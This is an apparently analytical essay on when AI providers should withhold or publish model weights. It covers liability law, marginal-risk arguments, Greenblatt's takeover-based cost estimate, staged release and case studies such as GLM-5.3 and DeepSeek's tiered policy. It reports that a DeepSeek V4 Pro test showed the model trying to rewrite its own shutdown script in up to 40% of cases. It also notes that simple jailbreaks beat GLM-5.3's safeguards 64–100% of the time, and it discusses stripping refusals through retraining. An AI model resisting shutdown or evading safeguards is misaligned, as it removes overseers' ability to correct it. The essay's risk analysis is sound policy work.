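### Responsibility for other people's crimes

One objection to the whole argument is that the attacker, not the provider, is responsible for an attack. People usually accept this reasoning for ordinary products. They don't generally blame a knife manufacturer for a stabbing, even though the manufacturer could have predicted that some buyer would commit one.

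Negligent entrustment is the legal exception closest to the case of model weights. In US law, a person who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend can be liable if the friend crashes. The lender is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular person was likely to use the car dangerously.

That condition makes the doctrine a poor fit for a public download. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, victims' families argued that any sale of a military-style rifle to civilians was negligent entrustment. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the state's supreme court rejected that theory because the families had not alleged that the sellers had reason to think the direct buyer, the gunman's mother, was dangerous. The court allowed a separate claim about the rifle's advertising to continue. A provider that publishes weights similarly knows that some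 recipients will be dangerous, but not which ones.

A provider that gates its downloads and approves a named applicant despite clear warning signs would be much more like the person who lent the car. This kind of liability could therefore give providers a perverse incentive not to learn who their users are.

Negligent entrustment therefore gives the argument only limited support. But tort law mainly settles who must pay after someone has been hurt, whereas the provider is deciding what to do beforehand. The provider's choice can affect how many people die even if the attacker deserves all the blame. Compensation and punishment are also much less useful after a mass-casualty attack than after a car crash. Koessler and colleagues accept that causing harm is not enough for liability, and think risk limits for AI companies are most justified where a single event could do large-scale harm and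 no downstream developer could be held to account.

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, divides responsibility according to what each party controls. He makes developers responsible for testing and release, product builders for what a system can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. Governments already divide responsibility for cars and drinking in a similar way. Carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

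Buytaert would allow publication by default. Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, but thought one eventually would.

This view is closer to the argument for withholding than it appears. If responsibility follows control, the provider is responsible for the release decision, and Buytaert grants that releasing a catastrophic model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. The two positions still differ on the burden of proof. Buytaert places it on whoever wants to stop a release, while the safety margin in the release rule places it on whoever wants to go ahead. Both can be right, because Buytaert's test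 is for governments, which can silence a developer by force, and a provider can hold itself to a stricter standard.

### When others have released or soon will

A provider may accept all of this and still reply that someone else will publish a similar model. The best-known framework for testing this reply comes from Kapoor and colleagues. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of added, or marginal, risk and asks how easily society could defend against it. Finally, the analyst states all uncertainties and assumptions.

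When Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this framework, they found six of them incomplete. In their own analysis, they found considerable marginal risk from open image generators that people use to make sexual images of others without consent. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. Open models have become much better at hacking since they made that judgement in February 2024, so a provider can't rely on it now. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes. They also warned that their framework isn't a complete method for release decisions, because it leaves out benefits and unknown dangers.

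Marginal risk can change whether a provider should decline to release. Suppose a rival has published an equally capable model, and three-quarters of the expected harm would happen anyway. R then falls from 10 to 2.5, and even a licence that removes only 5% leaves a total of about 3.4, below the limit of 8.

It is hard to show that three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 AI companies' safety frameworks refer to competitors' models in this way. For misuse, the reasoning holds only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A little-known model from a small laboratory may therefore be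 a poor substitute for a famous one, even if it does equally well in tests.

The reasoning works even less well for accidents. The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* draws an analogy with two careless biology laboratories, each with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. The second laboratory clearly can't excuse itself by pointing to the first. But the two could have separate accidents, so the second laboratory's marginal risk is almost 1% per month, and the example is an argument against calculating marginal risk badly rather than against using it. Copies of two similar models resemble the laboratories when the danger is loss of control, but the second model adds less risk when the danger is a terrorist who needs only one good model.

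A contribution to harm can look negligible because the other contributions were enough to cause it. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable. Similarly, if a provider justifies releasing a model by pointing to a rival's reckless release, that defence may be weak in law even if the provider's own release added little risk.

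Releases that each stay within a limit can also exceed it together. In the example where R fell to 2.5, each release adds about 2.4 after the licence takes effect, so four releases add 9.5, which is over the limit of 8. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the last one a "slippery slope". One remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, which *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes as a "pre-AI" baseline.

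A provider needs both comparisons, because the fixed baseline shows whether the total risk is still tolerable and the current one shows whether withholding this model would reduce it. If an equally capable model is in wide use and attackers could easily switch to it, the argument for withholding a second one is weak because doing so would achieve little. A provider that lowers e because people will switch models to escape its licence must also lower R, because they could also switch if it withheld the weights.

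A release that a rival is only expected to make should count for much less. The expectation is often reasonable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer ones rather than leave the field to China. But Chinese policy could change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Koessler and colleagues also argue that if every company counts its competitors' expected releases, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

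Withholding a model is useful even if a rival will publish a similar one in six months, because it gives hospitals and software companies those six months to fix their systems.

### What the world loses when a provider withholds

Withholding a model also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). If every provider withheld its strongest models, a few companies would decide who could use them and for what. Kapoor and colleagues add that products that depend on the same model can all fail in the same way.

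The provider may itself gain from withholding a model because it can charge for access, and its safety argument can then also serve its commercial interests. Anthropic, which sells a competing hosted model, argued in September that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download it. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but such interests are a good reason for providers to publish their estimates and let outsiders check them. The concentration objection is also weaker when only a few models fail the test, since models slightly behind the frontier can remain open, and much stronger if every new model fails.

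A decision not to release has a more immediate effect on defenders, who lose an alternative to hosted models. Those models sometimes refuse to help with legitimate security work because their filters can't distinguish it from an attack. The security blogger knightmare (2026) writes in *開放權重之爭*, on a Taiwanese technology site, that this was reportedly why Hugging Face turned to a Z.ai model after the July break-in. Tse and colleagues hold that open release can strengthen a society's defences, but lowers overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers gain ability.

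The release rule can include this benefit in R, because preventing attacks reduces harm. If defenders' use of the open model would prevent 3 of the 10 units of harm, R falls to 7. With a licence that removes 5%, the total is about 7.7, and the provider may release. Such a large reduction is more plausible for cyberattacks, where a company can install a fix within days, than for a new virus, where a vaccine takes months.

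However, the provider should count as a benefit of release only what defenders couldn't get another way. Hospitals and security firms could get much of the defensive benefit through special access to a hosted version with fewer refusals. So could safety researchers, except those who need to alter the weights or study the model's internal calculations, which most hosted services don't allow.

### Greenblatt's case for accepting the cost

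In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further and argues that the benefits to safety could outweigh even a very large number of deaths. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 had reached that level.

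Greenblatt estimates that open models at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded hosted models had the ability. The estimate comes mostly from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some even worse pandemics. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

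At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that open weights would provide that much more ordinary benefit than the same model on a hosted service. On these estimates, release does more harm than good, and Greenblatt agrees with the argument for withholding.

A larger danger reverses the conclusion. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually take over at roughly 30%, and expects about 20% of people to die from takeover and other AI-related causes. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A release that reduced this toll by one part in 16,000 would save as many people as it killed in a year. Greenblatt thinks open models probably reduce it by more than that, because they help researchers outside the companies study safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

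The argument is weakest on whether open weights raise or lower the risk of takeover. Greenblatt acknowledges that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which could raise that risk. If the overall effect were an increase of one part in 16,000, the expected deaths from release would be double the misuse estimate. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the case depends on judging whether open models help safety more than they speed up dangerous progress.

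One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the full-size DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, a provider could publish a small model and withhold the large one, and researchers would lose little. A commenter replied that people did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones.

Greenblatt also attaches conditions that make the argument much less permissive than its conclusion suggests. Open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up the discovery of better AI methods by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. It would also be harder to justify if companies gave outside researchers better access, or if governments and companies handled future risks well. Open models now trail hosted ones by only months, so a provider would have to check these conditions before every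 new release.

Greenblatt also doesn't think a company should make this trade for everyone else. He calls such a release "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, made the decision. He advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against these releases, but he doesn't campaign for them himself. A provider therefore can't cite his estimate as permission to publish, but the estimate is a serious reason not to assume that withholding a model always saves lives.

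### Delay and partial release

A provider can release a withheld model later but can't recall one it has published, so waiting is valuable when better information is on its way. Suppose R, the harm from releasing the model without a licence, is equally likely to be 4 or 16, and six months of testing will reveal which. If a licence prevents 5% of that harm, publishing today means an expected harm of 9.5. If the provider waits and publishes only if R is 4, the expected harm falls to 1.9. By waiting, the provider loses six months of the model's benefits, or all of them if R is 16.

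Delay can do irreversible harm too, for example to a patient who would have benefited from a product built on the model. But the provider can end the delay whenever the evidence improves. Waiting is hardest to defend when no test is planned and nothing is likely to change, because the delay then amounts to a permanent refusal.

The premise most open to challenge is that no lesser measure would be enough. Some measures lower R directly. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology data from a model's training could cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three, and that much stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA could eliminate most of that risk at the level of capability he considers. If filtering halved R from 10 to 5, the model would pass without any use restrictions. If R started at 20, halving it would not be enough, even with a licence that removes 5%.

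Other measures limit who gets the weights. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, want a model's openness to depend on how well its provider has demonstrated safety. Their *Beyond the Binary* proposes that most models remain fully open. If a model exceeds a defined risk limit but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could apply to download the weights, much as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could run and test the model in a controlled environment (a sandbox) without receiving the weights. A shorter article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggests that providers might also limit some weights to approved uses.

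Tse and colleagues propose a similar scheme with three zones. In the green zone, the provider fully releases a model only if the risk remains broadly acceptable after others have removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the provider releases it in stages or to selected users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Notably, a leading developer of open models has put its name to a framework with a red zone, though the framework is voluntary and leaves much to the developer's judgement.

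These proposals improve the argument by adding options between its two extremes. A model can fail the test for public release and still pass for a small group of laboratories, where a licence binds named institutions with much to lose. The main danger is a leak, as happened with the first LLaMA model. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 63% with 100 and 87% with 200. If a leak does as much harm as publication (R = 10) and the licence does nothing to reduce that harm, adding the same margin of 1 gives totals of about 2, 7.3 and 9.7. Under a limit of 8, the provider could therefore admit 100 laboratories but not 200.

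## How developers have decided whether to release

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in stages during 2019. When it announced the model in February, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and online abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two Brown University graduates had already published a copy they had trained themselves.

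The licence hardly mattered, because OpenAI's version of the MIT licence only asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to say when they had written something with it. Any protection came from the nine-month delay, which gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and build programs that detect machine-written text. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is mainly useful as an early example of releasing a model in stages.

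### Meta's thresholds

In February 2025 Meta described in advance when it would refuse to publish a model. Its *Frontier AI Framework* starts from a list of catastrophes. One is a fully automated break-in to a company network that follows good security practice. Another is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. Meta then places each model at one of three levels:

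- Moderate risk: the model wouldn't significantly help anyone cause such a catastrophe. Meta may release it with suitable safeguards.
- High risk: the model would help significantly, but not enough to make the catastrophe possible. Meta doesn't release it, and limits access to a small research team until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- Critical risk: the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and no safeguard would prevent this in the planned form of release. Meta stops development.

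The word "uniquely" makes the critical level a test of marginal risk. If a rival had already published a model with the same capability, Meta's model would no longer be the only source of it, and Meta might not have to stop work. The reference to the planned form of release makes the test stricter for open weights, because users can run the model without a filter that would make a hosted version acceptable.

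Meta defines these levels by what a model would enable people to do, so the weapons ban in Llama's use policy does not affect a model's level. The difficult judgement is what counts as "significant" help, which the framework does not quantify. Meta's own staff decide whether a model provides it.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". It still publishes some models, including Muse Glimmer. That model's licence, Apache 2.0, forbids no uses, so Meta can't have relied on a ban on weapons work to make the release acceptable.

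### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI faced the question again in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the release twice that summer. The second time, in July, he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and pointed out that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI released gpt-oss together with *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its main test of how dangerous the model could become if a skilled, well-funded attacker retrained it. Testing the model as released couldn't show this, because it refuses many dangerous requests and nobody had tried to make it good at them. So the researchers retrained it themselves, making one version as capable as possible at tasks relevant to biological weapons and another at hacking.

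OpenAI compared the retrained versions of gpt-oss with leading open-weight models and with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology it was perhaps slightly ahead of the other open models, but not by enough to change much about what attackers could do. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for release, and published the weights on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a very short usage policy that asks people to obey the law.

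In this test, the researchers assumed that no attacker would comply with the licence and asked whether the release would still be acceptable. Any provider could do the same, and would then have no reason to argue about how many attackers would comply.

The result becomes less certain with time, though, because an attacker in 2027 can apply better training methods and tools to the same weights. OpenAI itself also chose the attack, the comparison models and the danger level, although outside experts reviewed the work. The comparison with other open models has the weakness described in the previous section, since gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer's release.

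### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The hardest public case so far is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai specifically trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks.

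Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and planned to have selected security partners evaluate the model first. Everyone else would get it in two weeks. In a launch post quoted by traeai, the company wrote that the model's abilities could help defenders find and fix weaknesses earlier but also created "clear dual-use risks". ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

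Z.ai announced the release date before it had its partners' results. It could still have cancelled if they had found something alarming, but that would have been awkward after it had publicly promised the model within a fortnight. It released the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so the whole delay lasted 11 days. The licence is close to MIT, apart from one clause that applies above $10 billion, so it did not restrict hacking.

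Z.ai said it had protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training applies to a private copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's approach as temporary guardrails. It contrasts them with the permanent rule at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations must register before they can use the models best at exploiting flaws.

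On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the model can build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could in the spring. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the two models as close in ability. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai's release of the model had significantly increased what malicious hackers can do.

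Even the lower figure leaves little protection. If each try had an independent 64% chance of success, an attacker would get through within three tries about 95% of the time. Real tries are probably not independent, since a request that fails once may keep failing, but a patient attacker can also switch techniques.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers come to see open ones as dangerous. But other evidence supports its claim about GLM-5.3's ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published its own assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AISI had earlier put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, only four to seven months behind the leading closed models, which makes a result like Anthropic's plausible.

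Part of the difference in safeguards comes from hosting rather than training. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, behind filters that users of a downloaded model could leave out. That part of the difference would remain even if Z.ai had trained its model to refuse as carefully as Anthropic does. Better training would still have helped, because attackers would have needed time and skill to undo it.

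Others drew nearly the opposite lesson from the release. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. Some experts quoted there compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The analogy is limited because Linux's maintainers can remove a flaw from millions of machines by sending out a repair, but a corrected GLM-5.3 would not change an attacker's old copy.

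The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the model a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities. If he is right, the main questions are when attackers will get these abilities and whether defenders will get them first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is good evidence that a head start helps defenders. But Anthropic chose the partners, so a small company outside the programme got no direct benefit, whereas it could download GLM-5.3 the day the weights appeared.

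Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Neither side has measured whether it has helped defenders more than attackers, which would be hard to do because a prevented attack leaves little evidence. In November, Z.ai put its name to the framework with Concordia AI whose green zone requires the risk to stay broadly acceptable after others have removed the safeguards. On Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 would have had trouble meeting that requirement for cyberattacks unless Z.ai could show that defenders' gains, or the weakness of real attackers, offset the risk.

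### Large 4 and Ergo

Mistral and Amazon made their release decisions within six weeks of each other and chose very different licences. Mistral publicly admitted that Large 4 could make attacks easier and promised stronger safeguards later, but it has not publicly explained why it found the risk acceptable in October. The licence can't be the reason, because it forbids no uses.

Amazon said it hadn't tested Ergo for the uses that EU law classes as high-risk. Those are ordinary products such as hiring software, so the statement doesn't show how Amazon judged the danger of a large cyberattack. Ergo's licence forbids such attacks and circumventing the model's safeguards, but altered copies were circulating the day after release. If Amazon was counting on the ban to keep the safeguards in place, the ban failed almost immediately. But Amazon may have assumed from the start that people would remove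 them, in which case the altered copies didn't change its estimate of the danger.

A more plausible defence of releasing Ergo would be that it adds little marginal risk. Anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored well above Ergo on the overall index described earlier, so an attacker who wants the most capable open model has little reason to choose Ergo. But a model with a lower overall score can still be stronger in one dangerous field, so Amazon would need to compare the two models on each risk separately.

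### DeepSeek's three tiers

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which stated for the first time when it would not release a model's weights. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day. Users had saved copies. It is unclear why DeepSeek removed the document or whether the policy remains in force.

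DeepSeek first reaffirms that it will keep publishing open weights and doesn't regard openness itself as a risk. It then covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These closely match the four systemic risks in the EU's Code, which DeepSeek has not signed.

According to 赵 (2026), in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek's evaluators ask of each risk what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given form of release would make the danger acceptable. The answer can differ between a hosted model and a download, so DeepSeek requires separate approval for each. Permission to put a model on its website doesn't include permission to publish the weights.

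Before an open release, the evaluators repeat the tests with the service's filters switched off, because testing only the hosted service can understate the risk. For example, DeepSeek asked an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess a version of its V4 Pro model, and one test checked whether the model would interfere with its own shutdown. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off.

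DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for each risk, so a model can be ordinary overall and still land in a high tier for hacking. The most complete account of the tiers is in 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its regular evaluation.
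- L2: it equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but remains below the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to certain red lines, apply its safeguards strictly, complete the tests without filters, consider a staged release and get the explicit approval of its ethics committee.
- L3: it equals or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and staff have recorded that margin internally.

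The five red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each takes into account where people would run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The margin serves the same purpose as m in the release rule, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis. The model's documentation would state that the evaluation took place, with a summary of the results and the reasons for release. That is more than many providers offer, but outsiders couldn't use it to check whether the margin was wide or thin.

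#### How the tiers would work in practice

GLM-5.3 is a useful trial case if we use Z.ai's figures and take Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the closed frontier. On CyberGym it beat both, which would put it in L3. On ExploitBench it trailed both, which would put it in L2 if it also matched the best open model. The choice of test, which is up to DeepSeek, would therefore determine the tier and whether a documented margin is needed. ExploitBench seems the better guide to the danger, because finding a known flaw is a smaller step towards an attack than exploiting one. In a third test, ExploitGym, Z.ai's time limits depended on how fast each model produces text, according to noze, so those limits don't show how long a real attack would take.

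A model's tier can also change while the model stays the same. If a rival publishes something stronger, a DeepSeek model in L2 drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. If a closed company makes a large advance, a model in L3 drops to L2. Neither event makes DeepSeek's model any less useful to a terrorist. DeepSeek's procedure therefore has the same problem as judging each release against the last one.

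DeepSeek has some protection against it. Its evaluators must record a release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, along with the likelihood, severity and main uncertainties. In every tier, DeepSeek won't proceed with a release if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). How much this general rule restrains an L1 release depends on whether staff closely examine a model that has already passed the comparison.

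DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether a company will keep such promises when they conflict with its commercial interests. DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, but several committee members would presumably have worked on the product they were voting on.

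#### The place of the licence

DeepSeek lists licence and acceptable-use terms among its direct safeguards for open weights, and 程 reports that these terms are supposed to cover all the harms in the policy. Yet DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which prohibits none of those harms. This safeguard will have no effect unless DeepSeek changes its licence for future models or attaches a separate use policy.

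A stricter licence would make little difference to whether DeepSeek releases a model. For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that keep working after release, which use restrictions don't reliably do. The tests run without filters are the part of the policy most likely to change a decision, and they measure what a model does for a user who hasn't agreed to any licence terms.

### What Beijing has signalled

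Webster argues that the Chinese government certainly has the power to stop Chinese firms from publishing weights, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 eight days after Webster's article appeared, so the government seems to have tolerated that model too.

The Chinese government has reasons to support open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors. They also undercut expensive American models while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that state support had played a substantial part in the growth of China's open models, but saw no guarantee that the support would last.

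President Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 is weak evidence either way. His call for openness attracted attention abroad, but Webster traces the wording to a government plan from 2017, before modern language models existed. Xi also ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

Official concern about misuse predates the speech. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body issued a new version of its safety framework, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and responds to the worldwide spread of open models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework also includes a scheme for grading risks. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that by July 2026 some policy analysts thought regulation might soon change. They were reacting to GLM-5.2, which is weaker than the models Chinese companies have published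 since.

Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to change the government's mind, because the authorities already monitor the platforms where people would have to organise, and the best open models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger, though a ban by then could stop only later models.

Companies may be preparing for such rules. Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to limit the risks of open release, according to 观察者网. This would change the model itself, so it would affect even users who never read the licence.

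### Between an open download and no release

These decisions show that a provider has options other than publishing a model or withholding it entirely. They differ in what they prevent, and most of all in what happens if a single copy of the weights leaks.

A gated download with identity checks keeps the weights from people who won't give a name, and makes it easier to prove that those who do have accepted the licence. It deters casual misusers and some criminals, but a determined criminal can use a false identity or a front company. A single leaked copy defeats the gate, because people who would have failed the check can then get the weights from someone else. The provider is left with, at best, a list of people who might have leaked them.

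Restricting the weights to vetted recipients, such as a few dozen university laboratories, makes a leak less likely because the provider can inspect each recipient's security and sue any that breaks its promises. But a leaked copy is as harmful as a published one, which is why release to 100 laboratories was acceptable in the earlier example but release to 200 was not. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, even a small chance of a leak may be too high.

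With hosted access first and weights later, the provider can watch how people use the model and defenders can repair systems before attackers get a private copy. The value depends heavily on the length of the delay. Take a software company that needs 30 days to fix a flaw and get the fix to its customers. If a partner finds the flaw on the first day of an 11-day head start, like the one for GLM-5.3, attackers have the weights for 19 days before the fix is in place. Project Glasswing's partners had roughly four months between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which would leave the same company about three months to spare. (The 30 days are invented, and many hospitals take longer.)

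During the hosted period, nobody outside the provider has the weights, so they can leak only through theft or a disloyal employee. A leak ends the head start the same day, and the provider may not notice for some time.

*Media Monitor* reports that many experts want a staged release, in which a model begins closed and becomes more accessible as its safety is assured. Z.ai scheduled its release by date rather than by evidence of safety, and then moved ahead of that schedule. Waiting for a set date is reasonable when the aim is only to give defenders time, but a provider that wants to find out whether the model is safe enough has to be prepared to find that it isn't.

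A provider can also publish a less capable version and keep the stronger one on its servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 for nine months. Researchers get weights to study, and the public gets a model it can run privately. If the weaker version is safe to publish, it doesn't matter who copies it, so this approach withstands a leak better than any form of gating. The remaining risks are that the stronger version leaks, or that someone trains the weaker one until it catches up. A provider can check for the second risk before release with a study like OpenAI's worst-case study. Releasing only the weaker version disadvantages users with a legitimate need for the missing ability, including security teams if the provider has removed hacking skills.

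Removing dangerous material from the training data achieves the same end more selectively. A model trained without detailed virology may still be excellent at law or programming, and every copy has the same gap, so a leaked copy is no more dangerous than the published one. The larger danger is that someone trains the missing knowledge back in and shares the result. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such changes, but *Media Monitor* mentions a recent study that found that no current approach withstands every attack.

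Filtering training data is much harder for hacking than for virology. Z.ai described GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. "Emergent" is slightly generous, since Z.ai also trained the model on security tasks, and a provider could leave that training out. But a model that can repair large programs will also be able to identify many of their weaknesses, and filtering is unlikely to remove the second ability without harming the first.

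A provider can combine these choices, for example by filtering out biological data, giving defenders hosted access for six months and then publishing the weights if the test results are acceptable. A licence can accompany any of them. It is most effective for the vetted group, where the provider knows who each recipient is and each has something to lose, and least effective once the weights are public.

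### The cases compared

| Case | Risk test | Did the licence count as a safeguard? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Evidence of misuse as larger versions came out | No, it only asked for responsible use | Full weights after nine months |
| Meta's framework (2025) | Whether the model would significantly help cause, or uniquely enable, a catastrophe | Not part of the thresholds | No release at high risk, no further development at critical risk |
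| gpt-oss (2025) | Ability after hostile retraining, compared with o3 and other open models | No, the test assumed an attacker who ignores it | Delayed, then published |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Evaluation by selected security partners | No, it has no ban on hacking | Published after 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Unclear | No, it forbids no uses | Published, with stronger safeguards promised later |
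| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Unclear | It forbids attacks and circumvention, but its weight in the decision is unclear | Published, with altered copies online the next day |
| DeepSeek's policy (December 2026) | Comparison with open and closed models, then distance from red lines | Listed as one, although DeepSeek mainly uses MIT | No open release in L3 without a documented margin |
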